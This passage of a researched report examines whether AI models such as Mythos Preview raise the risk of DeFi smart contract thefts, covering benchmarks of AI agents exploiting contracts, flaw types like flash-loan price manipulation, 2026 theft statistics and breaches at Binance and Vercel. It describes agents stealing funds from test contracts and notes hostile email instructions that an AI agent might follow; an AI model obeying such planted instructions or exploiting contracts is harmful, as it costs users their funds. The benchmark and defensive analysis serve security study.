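CISA issued the directive partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch and an attack, but it did not ask agencies to patch everything quickly. At one large agency CISA analysed, only 1% of flaws needed a fix within three days and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, still expected three-day deadlines to come up often and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them.

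The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It warned that people might mistake them for a schedule that every organisation should follow. CISA's acting director encouraged this reading to some extent by urging all the agency's partners to adopt similar policies, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

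The directive already affects private companies through their government contracts. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, told suppliers to adopt new vulnerability rules by the same December date. Wiley Rein expected other government contracts to follow. A hospital that uses one of these cloud services might benefit from faster patching without any new duty of its own.

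The FTC has continued to enforce reasonable security, but the cases concern older and more ordinary failures. On 5 June it gave final approval to an order against Illuminate Education, a school software company, according to the National Law Review's *When “We Take Security Seriously” Isn’t Enough* (2026). Mondaq's *FTC’s Proposed Consent Order with Illuminate Education* lists poor patching among the alleged failures, along with storing students' information in plain text until at least January 2022. The order shows that poor patching can contribute to a violation, but it does not settle whether a company with a normal monthly patching schedule is now too slow.

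The FTC has applied the same duty to crypto. Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders* describes the agency's complaint against Illusory, which ran a service for moving assets between blockchains. In 2022, attackers exploited a flaw in the company's smart contract, causing more than $100 million in losses. The FTC alleged that Illusory had failed to use reasonable software development practices and had misrepresented how good its practices were.

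## Why did DeFi consider itself especially exposed?

An attacker who finds a flaw in a DeFi program can often take the money within seconds, and no bank can reverse the transfer. Crypto writers stressed this in the weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and added that DeFi's code is public and hard to repair. Those worries were mostly reasonable. The writers were less convincing when they claimed that AI would weaken the approvals and delays that guard DeFi, and that Mythos Preview was a bigger threat than quantum computing. Tests of AI agents on smart contracts give more reason to worry about small contracts that have had little review than about large ones that auditors have examined many times.

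### How a smart contract guards money

A smart contract is a program stored at a fixed address on a blockchain, with its own balance. To use it, someone sends a transaction that specifies the address, the function to run and any amounts involved. The network runs that function and cancels the whole transaction if any step fails. No employee reviews a withdrawal before it goes through, so one missing check in the code can be enough to lose the money.

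SafeMoon, a crypto token, had a function that destroyed tokens without checking whether the caller owned them. In March 2023 an attacker made $8.6 million by using it to destroy other people's tokens, which pushed up the price of the rest. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in a collection of 541 real attacks on smart contracts since 2020.

### What worried the crypto press

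CoinDesk warned on 8 April that a model like Mythos could read the public code behind roughly $200 billion in smart contracts and list every weakness at almost no cost. Cryptonewz reproduces the article as *Move over bitcoin and quantum risks* (2026). CoinDesk seems to have softened its headline, since a summary on todayonchain.com describes Mythos as changing "everything for DeFi", while the updated article says it may have "major implications".

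DeFi developers publish their code so that users can check what they are trusting with their money. This practice is less unusual than CoinDesk implied, because the code of Linux and OpenBSD is public too. Secrecy might not help much either, since 116 of the 541 attacked contracts had no public source code, only the compiled version that the blockchain runs. A more distinctive feature of DeFi is that anyone can look up a contract's balance, so attackers can start with the richest targets.

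CryptoSlate's *Anthropic’s secretive Mythos AI can hunt crypto smart contract flaws* emphasised DeFi's irreversible transfers and small teams. Banks have central controls that can stop a suspicious payment, but a blockchain carries out any transaction that satisfies the code. A handful of developers may also maintain an ageing program that holds hundreds of millions of dollars.

Many of these programs are impossible to fix because developers normally can't edit a contract once it is on the blockchain. They can plan ahead by using a proxy, a contract that keeps the public address and forwards each request to a second contract containing the program. The owner can later point the proxy at a corrected program. Only 153 of the 541 attacked contracts used a proxy, so developers couldn't install a fix at the same address for the other 388.

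Even telling the owner about a flaw can be difficult. In a project for Anthropic and the research programme MATS, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested AI agents on smart contracts and found two previously unknown flaws in live contracts. The developers of one contract did not reply, and an anonymous rescuer moved the money to safety and returned it to its owners. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of the other, and four days after the agent discovered the flaw, an attacker used it to take about $1,000.

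DeFi programs also depend on one another. For example, a lending program might look up a token's price on an exchange program. An attacker can take out a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction, and use it to push that price up. The attacker then borrows too much against the overpriced token and repays the flash loan. This may happen even when both programs work as intended. About 23% of the 541 attacks involved price manipulation. Hypernative's *From EVMbench to Mythos* (2026) points out that new connections between programs can create vulnerabilities that did not exist when auditors checked the programs.

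Several of these sources are in the security business. Hypernative sells blockchain monitoring. Deddy David, whom CryptoSlate quotes most, runs the blockchain security firm Cyvers. Brave New Coin's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Is a Bigger Threat to DeFi Than Quantum Computing* quotes Alex Stamos, product chief of the security firm Corridor, on how soon other models might catch up. CryptoSlate's other two experts run Nansen, a trading platform, and Quantus, a cryptography firm. CoinDesk quoted no outside experts.

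David estimated that AI-driven exploits could cost crypto between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars, but CryptoSlate does not explain how he got this range. The attackers in the CyberChainBench collection made about $1.1 billion in total, $513 million of it in one attack, and the median was $49,000. Losses of hundreds of millions would therefore have a precedent, but losses of several billion would exceed what all of those attackers made combined.

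### A fix that waits in public

A multisig, short for multi-signature, requires several people (for example, three out of five) to sign a change before it can happen. Each person signs with a private key, which is a secret number. A timelock delays an approved change for a set period. Both protect users against the people who run a protocol. One dishonest developer can't replace the code alone, and if three conspire, users have time to notice and withdraw their money.

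The waiting period becomes a problem when the change is a security fix. Suppose a lending protocol holds $40 million, needs three of five signatures to change its code and has a 48-hour timelock. Its developers discover a flaw that would let anyone withdraw other people's deposits. They write a corrected program, collect the signatures and submit the change. Attackers can now compare the old program with the new one, as they can with any patch, but this patch won't take effect for two days.

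A pause function would help a lot. It lets an authorised person stop withdrawals at once, without waiting for the timelock:

| Hours after the fix becomes public | Without a pause function | With a pause function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Deposits remain exposed | The team has already stopped withdrawals |
| 1 | Attackers study the difference between the programs | Attackers study the difference between the programs |
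| 24 | An attacker has a working exploit and can take the money | An attacker has a working exploit, but the contract refuses the withdrawal |
| 48 | The fix takes effect, perhaps too late | The fix takes effect and the team reopens the protocol |

The 24-hour figure is an assumption based on Anthropic's Linux exploits, and probably a generous one. In one CyberChainBench test, the researchers told agents which function was flawed and what type of flaw it had, which is roughly what an attacker could learn from a waiting fix. The agents had 30 minutes per contract, and the best agent took, on average, about 44% as much money as the original attacker did.

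Pausing also has drawbacks. Honest users can't withdraw their money, and other programs that rely on the paused one may stop working. Someone also has to hold the power to freeze everybody's funds, which many DeFi users wanted to get away from. A team that left out the pause function can't add one in an emergency, because that change must also wait 48 hours.

The team also has to pause the protocol before the attack, because nearly all the attacks in CyberChainBench took place within a single transaction, which leaves no time for a person to react. Hypernative tries to detect preparations, such as someone deploying an attack contract, and says its software can pause a protocol within seconds. That could stop some thefts, but a false alarm would shut out every user.

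### Does AI wear down multisigs and timelocks?

Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that defences "whose security value comes primarily from friction rather than hard barriers" could become much weaker against attackers with AI. CoinDesk applied this to multisigs, timelocks and audits, arguing that they slow an attack without blocking it in the code. Brave New Coin went further and wrote that Anthropic had raised a specific concern about the defences DeFi relies on most.

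Anthropic's remark comes from a passage on the Linux operating system. It refers to protections that make an exploit tedious to build, and these matter less when a model can work through tedious steps quickly. The researchers added that hard barriers were still important.

A multisig is much closer to a hard barrier. An attacker with two of the three required signatures gains nothing by resubmitting them. To forge the third, the attacker would have to calculate someone's private key, and the best known method for ordinary computers takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. At a trillion steps a second, that would take about ten billion billion years.

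An attacker could still steal keys, deceive the people who hold them, or look for a flaw in a function that needs no signatures, as in the SafeMoon case. A multisig never protected against that kind of flaw, and AI has not made multisigs any weaker.

CoinDesk's argument about timelocks was stronger. A 48-hour delay is a hard rule because nobody can shorten it, but its value depends on what people do in that time. If the change is malicious, users could have an AI model read the new code and warn them. If the change fixes a flaw, the delay holds up defenders while attackers try to exploit it, and the risk grows as attackers get faster.

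The argument applies best to audits. Auditors have limited time to search for flaws, and an audit protects a contract only if they search better than attackers do. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) explains that defenders used to have an advantage because they could justify more expert work on a contract than an attacker could. That advantage shrinks when an agent can examine a contract for about a dollar.

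The same researchers tested whether friction still works against AI. Their system, DeLLMGuard, leaves a contract's source code public but spreads the running program over several addresses. An agent must work out how the parts fit together before it can look for flaws. On 387 vulnerable contracts, three agents correctly diagnosed the flaw 23.5% of the time without this protection and 6.6% with it. The protection still worked well when the researchers told the agents how it was built.

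In August 2026, some added difficulty could still defeat a lot of automated searching. It would probably do less to protect a contract holding $100 million, because tracing the connections by hand would be worth an attacker's time. The researchers intended only to make mass scanning more expensive. Their system also makes work harder for volunteers who look for flaws to report.

### Broken code, broken mathematics

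CoinDesk and Brave New Coin both thought the flaws Mythos Preview found in cryptography libraries mattered most for crypto. These flaws affected code for TLS, which protects connections to websites, AES-GCM, which encrypts data, and SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote servers. CoinDesk correctly reported that such flaws could let someone forge certificates or read private messages. But according to Carlini and colleagues, they all came from mistakes in implementing the algorithms. The mathematics was still sound, and programmers could fix the code.

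For example, wolfSSL, which makes the library of the same name, says Mythos Preview's findings led to eight published vulnerabilities and a new release. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5194* describes one of the flaws that the release fixed. When the library verified certain signatures, it didn't check the length of the digest, a short fingerprint of the signed data, so an attacker could get it to accept a forged certificate.

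The flaw was in how one library checked ECDSA signatures, a type that Bitcoin and Ethereum also use, and it did not break ECDSA elsewhere. Bitcoin and Ethereum computers check payments with their own code, without TLS, and would still reject a payment that the owner's key had not signed. A TLS flaw could hurt crypto users in other ways, for instance by letting someone impersonate a wallet's website and trick them into signing a bad payment.

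A large enough quantum computer could calculate a private key from the matching public key, which a Bitcoin or Ethereum user reveals when making a payment. It could then sign payments that the whole network would accept. It could also defeat a three-of-five multisig by calculating three of the keys. Chris Smith of Quantus, a company with an interest in the subject, correctly told CryptoSlate that even flawless software would then be insecure.

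CryptoSlate concluded that quantum computing was the more serious but less immediate threat. This is a better summary than Brave New Coin's headline, which called Mythos the bigger threat to DeFi. By April, AI agents had already stolen funds from smart contracts in simulations, whereas no quantum computer could break Bitcoin's or Ethereum's keys.

Brave New Coin was too relaxed when it called quantum computing "a problem for another decade". CryptoSlate reported that Google wanted the industry to finish moving to quantum-resistant cryptography by 2029. *Why I stopped betting on Bitcoin*, a personal blog post, describes research published on 30 March in which Google estimated that a quantum computer could break the cryptography of Bitcoin and Ethereum with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, its basic units. That is about a twentieth of the previous estimate.

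Neither number is an estimate of when such a machine will exist. But a blockchain's developers may need years to agree on new signatures and get millions of users to move their money. Those developers may have to start on the later threat now, while individual DeFi teams deal with the nearer one.

### How well AI agents attack smart contracts

CoinDesk and Brave New Coin relied on Anthropic's results for operating systems, browsers and cryptography libraries. Other researchers had tested agents directly on smart contracts. Xiao and colleagues published their study in December 2025. In February, OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench (OpenAI, *Introducing EVMbench*, 2026). In March, Peng, Wu and Zhou repeated parts of it and added newer attacks (*Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, 2026). CyberChainBench followed in June.

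In the exploit tests, an agent attacks a contract on a private blockchain that holds no real money, and the software measures how much the agent takes. The EVMbench row shows the task counts and top scores at the benchmark's launch, as reported in Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*.

| Test | What the agents faced | Were the flaws already public? | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
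| Xiao and colleagues, all past attacks | 405 contracts | Yes, and models may have seen many in training | Ten models together exploited 207 |
| Xiao and colleagues, recent attacks | 34 of those contracts | Yes, but only after the models' training data ended | Three models together exploited 19 |
| Xiao and colleagues, live contracts | 2,849 contracts | No | Two new flaws |
| EVMbench | 120 flaws to find, 45 to patch, 24 to exploit | Yes | 45.6% found, 41.5% patched, 72.2% exploited |
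| Peng and colleagues, new attacks | 22 contracts | Yes, but only after the models' release | 65% found, none exploited in 110 attempts |
| CyberChainBench | 541 flaws to find, 200 to exploit, 94 to patch | Yes, and models may have seen most in training | 37.5% found, 43.7% on exploiting, 23.4% patched |

EVMbench's 72.2% exploit score has probably had the most influence. Hypernative wrote that the benchmark showed AI "exploiting known smart contract bugs 72% of the time", but didn't mention that the score came from only 24 selected flaws. OpenAI's page now gives 71.0%, based on a slightly smaller benchmark of 117 flaws overall. Progress was fast, as GPT-5, released about six months before the top model, scored 33.3%. But OpenAI cautioned that widely used contracts get more scrutiny than those in the test and may be harder to exploit.

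OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that sells audits, found that at least four of the flaws labeled serious in EVMbench were not exploitable. One supposedly let an attacker create a huge balance by subtracting too much, but the contract used a version of its programming language that cancels the transaction when this happens. OpenZeppelin also suspected that models had been trained on the original audit reports. The company has a reason to play down automated competitors, but anyone can check its technical objections against the code.

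CyberChainBench gives some idea of how much remembering past attacks might help models. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified 36.3% of the flaws behind attacks before 2025, but only 20.9% of those behind later ones, which its training data should not have covered. Its exploit score fell much less, from 44.9% to 38.8%. Models may remember where a famous flaw was but still have to build most of the attack themselves.

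Peng and colleagues gave five agents six hours for each of 22 recent attacks, and none of the agents made a profit. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Xiao and colleagues had reported that Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 contracts that attackers had robbed after its training data ended.

The tests differed in difficulty. Xiao and colleagues started their agents with a million coins and counted the best of eight attempts. Peng and colleagues made their agents arrange the tokens they needed, and many failed to combine flash loans, approvals and other steps into a working attack. A thief without large funds would face the same problem. On the other hand, 22 attacks are a small sample, and one of the three researchers works for BlockSec, a company that sells smart contract security.

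The live contracts come closest to the threat that CoinDesk described, because they had no known flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two new flaws in 2,849 contracts. In one, a function meant to estimate a user's rewards also paid them out, so an agent could call it repeatedly and sell the tokens. The two exploits were worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 on every contract cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218.

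That is a poor return, but it would improve quickly as models got cheaper. Xiao and colleagues found that the computing needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. If the whole search became 70% cheaper, the same two flaws would yield about $2,650 in profit. However, contracts needed only $1,000 available for trading to be included in this test, so the result is weak evidence about a major exchange that professionals have audited repeatedly.

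Agents were worse at repairing contracts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped 98.9% of the attacks in CyberChainBench, but only 1.1% of the patches also let legitimate transactions through. Most of them blocked everyone. A team using AI for emergency fixes would still need someone to check that the protocol works afterwards.

All these scores probably understate what attackers could do by December 2026. CyberChainBench did not include Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's smart contract benchmark was one of the tests that contributed to the jump Epoch AI measured. OpenAI's GPT-6 models, which solved AISI's hardest network test, came out months after CyberChainBench.

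Real attackers were already trying to use AI in April, with mixed results. Hypernative had seen a rise in apparently AI-written attacks that failed as soon as they reached a real blockchain. In one case, a would-be thief seems to have believed a broken exploit worked because of a model's output. The thief also accidentally published the exploit's source code. Hypernative expected such failures to become rarer as the models improved.

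## Are smart contracts or the systems around them the weaker point?

Measured by money lost, the systems around smart contracts have been by far the weaker point. Flaws in contracts accounted for about half of crypto thefts in the first eleven months of 2026, but only 5% of the losses. Thieves stole most of the rest through private keys, signing systems or employees. No investigator seems to have publicly traced any of the largest thefts to a flaw that AI discovered.

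CoinDesk reported on 25 April that Mythos was making DeFi teams look beyond their smart contracts, according to Yellow's *Anthropic's Mythos Pushes DeFi To Rebuild Security After 12 April Hacks*. Four days later, CoinDesk's newsletter *The Protocol* repeated the argument (Nijkerk, 2026), quoting Paul Vijender, head of security at the risk management firm Gauntlet: "The bigger risks sit in infrastructure." Vijender worried less about contract exploits than about attackers using AI against people and infrastructure, which audits often leave out.

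### What surrounds a smart contract

Whoever controls the private keys controls the money. Large companies usually have a signing service, a system that holds the keys and signs transactions. An attacker who takes over the service can make it sign a transaction that steals the money, without seeing the keys.

A bridge moves assets between blockchains. The user locks tokens on the first chain, the bridge sends a message to the second, and a contract there releases the same number of tokens. If an attacker can forge the message, the contract releases tokens that nobody deposited. An oracle supplies contracts with outside data, such as prices. *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* (White) describes an attacker who forged a price update that made a small amount of collateral appear to be worth billions of dollars, then borrowed against it.

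Splitting a key among many holders doesn't always protect it. Chainflip, a service for swapping tokens between blockchains, divided its signing key among 150 computers, required 100 of them to sign, and changed the key every three days. An attacker still took $12 million with a transaction signed by that key, according to White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*. Chainflip said it had found out how the key was exposed but had not published an explanation.

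The cryptography beneath smart contracts can fail too. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, has warned people to treat BN254, a mathematical curve used in some privacy tools, as insecure against ordinary computers. According to White's *Assume it's cooked*, the foundation did not explain the weakness but said it did not affect Ethereum itself or ordinary wallets. Tornado Cash, which hides where payments come from, relies on the curve and held about $491 million. Nobody can change its contracts, so the foundation told users to withdraw their money over the following weeks.

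AI may matter most in obscure code such as advanced cryptography. The security firm zkSecurity argues that this code used to have "a kind of accidental shelter", because few attackers understood it and simpler contracts often held more money. In 2026 the firm saw the first two known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits, programs that let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. Volunteers carried out one of them to rescue about $1.5 million.

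### The thefts of April 2026

April's exploits were an early test of Vijender's argument. The data site DefiLlama counted 28 that month, the most it had recorded, with losses of $635.2 million, according to The Defiant. Thefts from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, and KelpDAO, which issues a token backed by ether, made up 91% of the losses. Whale Alert's *April 2026 was crypto’s most-hacked month* (2026) gives the points of entry.

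| Theft | Amount | Point of entry | Was AI shown to be involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KelpDAO, 18 April | $293 million | A forged message on a bridge | No, though investigators suspected it |
| Drift, 1 April | $285 million | Deception of people (social engineering) | No, though investigators suspected it |
| The other 26 | About $57 million in total | Lending pools, vaults, staking contracts, oracle settings and bridges | Claimed for one theft of about $100,000, from the Zerion wallet |

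The figures for the smaller losses are rough. Global Ledger, a blockchain analytics firm, put the third-largest loss, from Grinex, at $19.4 million. According to Cryptonewz, the security firm PeckShield put it at $13.74 million, behind a $20 million theft from Rhea Finance.

Both big thefts fit Vijender's view, but KelpDAO's is a borderline case. A bridge includes both contracts and the systems that send and check its messages, so analysts might blame either the contract for accepting a false message or the infrastructure for delivering it. Their choice greatly affects the statistics, because this one theft was larger than some estimates of all losses from contract bugs in the first half of 2025.

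The damage also spread to Aave, a large lending protocol where people had borrowed against KelpDAO's token. Aave's lenders were at risk because of a bridge that Aave did not run. By late April, a rescue effort had collected about $301 million in commitments, according to Nijkerk, although much of that still needed approval.

The evidence that AI helped the thieves is thin. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports that, according to the blockchain investigator TRM Labs, the attackers appeared to have used AI to choose targets and design exploits. TRM Labs' own report, *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026*, says only that its analysts "have begun to speculate" about the attackers' methods. The analysts seem to have inferred AI use largely from the attacks' sophistication, but the same report also attributes to North Korea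 the $1.46 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, more than a year before Mythos Preview existed.

Other accounts were less cautious. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that AI amplified the thefts from KelpDAO, Drift and Zerion. An AI wrote the entry from press coverage, so it adds no independent evidence. North Korea denied involvement and called the accusations slander, according to crypto.news.

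### Contract flaws and other losses in 2025 and 2026

In Montgomery's *Purpose-Built Smart Contract Security vs. General-Purpose AI* (2026), the security company Cyfrin attributes roughly $263 million of the $3.1 billion lost to crypto exploits in the first half of 2025, or about 8%, to contract bugs. For 2026, Basis Desk's *Crypto Hacks Nearly Triple in 2026 as AI Accelerates Flaws* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Cointelegraph article, reports figures from Immunefi, a company that runs bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws). Immunefi took its loss totals from DefiLlama.

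| | First half of 2025 | January to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total losses | $3.1 billion | $8.84 billion |
| Losses from contract flaws | About $263 million (8%) | About $440 million (5%) |
| Largest single theft | Bybit, $1.46 billion | Binance, $6.3 billion |
| Contract flaws' share without that theft | 16% | 17% |
| Contract losses per month | $44 million | $40 million |

The fall from 8% to 5% is therefore very weak evidence about contracts. The Binance theft was so large that it shrank every other category's share. Without the largest theft in each period, the contract share hardly changed, and neither did the amount lost to contract flaws each month. The two columns come from different sources that may define a contract flaw differently, so small differences between them are not meaningful.

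Cyfrin's figure supports the right conclusion but is hard to confirm. Montgomery credits Chainalysis, another investigator, for the 2024 total in the same sentence, but doesn't make clear whether the $263 million also comes from Chainalysis. The $3.1 billion total must be based on a broad definition of losses, because TRM Labs counted only about $2.7 billion for all of 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *N Korea ‘Behind’ Over Half of 2025’s $2.7bn Crypto Theft*.

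Cyfrin's figure also leaves out a major contract exploit because it covers only the first half of the year. In November 2025, an attacker used a rounding error to steal more than $120 million from Balancer, a trading protocol, as Xiao and colleagues note. Including that theft brings contract losses for the year to at least $383 million, which would be 14% of TRM's total, or 11% of the $3.4 billion that Chainalysis counted. The 8% figure therefore probably understates the contract problem in 2025 somewhat, though contracts still accounted for a small share of the money lost. TRM likewise found that the biggest losses from 2023 to 2025 increasingly came from stolen keys, compromised signers and hacked suppliers.

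The Binance theft shows that a thief may not need a flaw in a smart contract. It began with deception, according to the Solana Foundation's security chief, Michael Coates, in Basis Desk's *Crypto Execs Warn of Autonomous AI Exploit Surge* (2026), another AI-written summary. A developer downloaded malicious code from a sponsored search result, and an employee ran unchecked software on a work computer during a job interview. The attackers then moved through Binance's internal systems to the ones that sign transactions. They never extracted the keys. On 29 October they moved most of the money in about 20 minutes, according to Security Buzz's *The Biggest Crypto Heist Ever Didn't Need a Single Stolen Key* (2026).

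The attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools during the hack (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*), but that is very different from an AI model finding the way in. The FBI blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Binance rebuilt the affected systems and withdrew the engineers' credentials (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*).

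Binance and Bybit are companies that hold customers' assets, so their losses are better evidence about exchanges than about DeFi. Even without Binance's losses, stolen keys and compromised infrastructure cost about $1 billion in 2026, more than twice as much as contract flaws did. Vijender's claim still holds, but a DeFi team that read only the headline totals would underestimate the risk from its contracts.

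### The Vercel breach

A crypto project with sound contracts and well-guarded keys can still depend on a web company it doesn't control. In April, Vercel, which hosts websites for many crypto companies, disclosed a breach that may have exposed its customers' API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to one another. According to Nijkerk, Vercel traced the break-in to Context.ai, an AI tool that an employee used with a Google Workspace account. Attackers compromised the connection between the tool and the account.

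None of this touched a blockchain. But if one of the stolen keys let an attacker edit a lending protocol's website, the attacker could make the "withdraw" button ask the user's wallet to approve a payment to the attacker instead. If the user approved, the blockchain would accept the payment because the signature would be genuine. An audit of the lending contract would not have examined the website, let alone an AI tool that somebody at the hosting company had connected to a work account.

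Nijkerk mentions no resulting crypto thefts, but projects had to replace their credentials and review their code. Diogo Mónica, co-founder of the crypto custodian Anchorage Digital, later warned companies against connecting work email to AI agents, because a hostile message could contain instructions that the agent would follow. Anchorage requires new staff to join in person and has employees write code on remote machines through locked-down laptops. Mónica estimated that these measures reduced the company's internal exposure by 90% to 95%, according to Basis Desk. These precautions are fairly ordinary, and similar ones might have blocked some steps in the Binance theft.

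### How exchanges and investors reacted

The largest crypto companies saw a need to test Mythos Preview on their own systems. Shopifreaks' *Major crypto exchanges including Coinbase and Binance are racing* (2026) reported in April that Coinbase's security chief, Philip Martin, had confirmed "close communication" with Anthropic about the model. Binance was already testing its systems with its own tools and Anthropic's publicly available models. Fireblocks, which provides technology for storing and moving crypto, said Claude Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities that earlier audits had missed.

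Fireblocks' claim suggests that companies could make progress without Mythos Preview, although Fireblocks did not say how serious the flaws were. Binance's experience shows the limits of this kind of testing: six months after it described its AI-assisted checks, attackers got in by persuading people to run malicious software. The checks may still have worked well on the code they covered.

Investors seemed less worried than security teams. Coinbase warned in its second-quarter outlook that Mythos could threaten crypto markets by attacking weak points in protocols and exchanges. It also reported that three-quarters of institutional investors still considered Bitcoin undervalued, according to DL News' *Anthropic’s new Mythos AI will hit crypto. Bitcoin investors don’t care*. Bitcoin investment funds had taken in just under $2 billion over the previous 30 days.

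These investors were judging Bitcoin's price, so the finding is little evidence of whether they trusted DeFi. Most DeFi programs run on other blockchains, so someone could expect a wave of contract thefts and still buy Bitcoin. Coinbase also earns money when people trade crypto. Despite the investors' optimism, Bitcoin fell from around $77,000 when DL News published its article to about $46,560 on 8 December, though a fall like that can have many causes.

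### From finding a flaw to taking the money

Some people in DeFi doubted that a model good at finding flaws would make thieves much richer. A thief who finds a flaw still has to build a working transaction, obtain any tokens it requires, act before someone pauses the protocol, and get away with the money. Recent models struggled with the early steps in some tests on smart contracts, and would-be thieves had deployed AI-written exploits that failed. After the Binance theft, the attackers spent days swapping and moving the funds while the FBI published their addresses and asked companies to block them.

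This argument gets weaker as models improve. Mónica said in November that over the previous three to six months, AI tools had gone from spotting bugs to writing complete exploits and carrying out intrusions by themselves. Coates added that cheaper attacks exposed smaller protocols that thieves might once have ignored. Both work in crypto security, and Basis Desk's summary includes no measurements for either claim.

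False alarms are another practical problem. Montgomery describes a demonstration in which Cyfrin's tool examined GhostLend, a lending protocol. GhostLend's withdrawal function sent out a user's tokens before recording that they had left. With some tokens, an attacker can exploit this mistake to steal funds, because the transfer also runs a program belonging to the recipient, which can request another withdrawal before the balance goes down. But GhostLend accepted only two tokens, and neither runs outside programs in this way, so nobody could have used the mistake to steal anything.

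A team that treats every such report as an emergency will waste a lot of time. Attackers have the same problem to some extent, since each false lead costs money to check, but they can try exploits on a private copy of the blockchain and discard the failures. The team has to be right about every warning it dismisses. It also has to remember why it dismissed each one, because GhostLend's harmless mistake would become dangerous if the protocol began to accept a different kind of token.

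Defenders have benefited too. Immunefi's programmes received 37 confirmed reports of critical flaws in November 2026, up from six a year earlier, according to Basis Desk. All 37 were in software already in use, and 19 put users' money directly at risk. Immunefi's head of security attributed the increase largely to AI. From January to November, projects paid 207 researchers $13.7 million for reporting critical flaws, compared with $6.1 million to 107 researchers a year earlier. The Solana Foundation said its AI tools for analysing live contracts had prevented over $5 million in losses in a month.

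The Immunefi figures are good evidence that AI helps honest researchers find serious flaws, but a thief with the same tools could have found any of those 37 flaws. The $5 million saved is also small compared with the $107.1 million stolen across crypto in November.

Stani Kulechov, the founder of Aave Labs, told CoinDesk that AI mostly intensified pressures DeFi already faced. Hayden Adams, who runs Uniswap Labs, expected teams that tested their systems early to pull ahead of the rest, according to Yellow. The security consultancy TrustedSec accepted that Mythos was very good at finding bugs, but thought stolen passwords, phishing and ransomware were still the bigger problem for most organisations.

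### Cyfrin's case for specialised tools

Cyfrin argued that DeFi's main mistake was checking code too late. A team typically writes a whole protocol, pays for an audit and then hurries to fix what the auditors found. In Montgomery's view, using Mythos at the end only improves that last check. The article recommends a specialised AI tool that developers use from the first day, which reviews each change, proposes fixes and keeps track of earlier decisions. It can also deploy the contracts on a private test network, where AI agents try to steal funds from them.

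Catching flaws before release is especially useful in DeFi, where teams often can't fix a contract afterwards. The GhostLend example also shows why knowing a project's details matters. But Cyfrin sells such a tool, Cygent, and the article consists of demonstrations and customer testimonials, with no test of Cygent against Mythos Preview or any other model.

Montgomery also understates what general models can do. Montgomery says Mythos has no built-in way to run an attack on a test blockchain, but the researchers who tested agents on smart contracts had already connected general models to one. A developer could do the same and give the model a file of past decisions to read. The advantage Cyfrin describes probably comes more from checking code early and from the tools around the model than from specialised AI.

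Even a perfect tool of this kind would not prevent most of the losses. If it had prevented every contract bug in Cyfrin's own figures for early 2025, thieves would still have taken more than $2.8 billion. It also comes too late for old contracts whose developers no longer maintain them.

### The debate after June, and what followed

The debate resumed when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Simon Dedic, founder of the investment firm Moonrock Capital, warned that the cost and skill needed to find contract flaws could fall almost to zero. Unaudited protocols would become easy targets, and because many DeFi projects copy one another's code, a thief could reuse one discovery against all the copies. Michael Egorov, co-founder of the exchange protocol Curve Finance, doubted that success with ordinary software would carry over to DeFi's unusual logic. He expected more trouble from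 badly configured multisigs and the suppliers of website code, according to BitcoinWorld's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI Sparks DeFi Security Debate Over Smart Contract Exploits* (2026).

Egorov and Dedic were each partly right. Most of the money was lost through compromised signing systems and deceived employees, as Egorov predicted. Dedic's prediction fits the number of thefts. DefiLlama recorded 377 incidents from January to November, up from 134 in the same months of 2025, while the median loss fell from $811,000 to about $400,000. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if attacking minor protocols had become cheaper.

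The timing also gives Dedic some support. Before April, the busiest month in DefiLlama's records had 15 incidents, so the first three months of 2026 had no more than 45. April added 28, which leaves at least 304 for May to November, or about 43 a month. But March and April had already set records while Anthropic was still restricting Mythos Preview, so something else started the rise. Weaker models may have contributed, DefiLlama may have added older incidents to its list later, and falling crypto prices would reduce the median loss in dollars even if thieves behaved the same way.

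The best-known suspected case of AI finding a contract flaw came before Mythos Preview was announced. On 8 January an attacker took $26.2 million from Truebit, whose vulnerable contract had been on Ethereum since 2021. A number in the pricing formula could grow too large and wrap around to a tiny one, so the attacker bought tokens for almost nothing and sold them back for ether. Twelve days earlier, the same address had robbed a much smaller protocol called Sparkle. Chainalysis concluded that the attacker had been searching methodically for vulnerabilities and moving up from small targets, according to BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says*.

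An old, neglected contract is a natural target for a cheap automated search. DL News quoted a researcher who called the Truebit attack a likely candidate for AI assistance, but it also reported that nobody had confirmed this. The blockchain records the transactions used to rob Truebit but not how the attacker found the flaw, so a patient person with ordinary scanning software could have left the same trail.

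## Can continuous remediation replace periodic patching?

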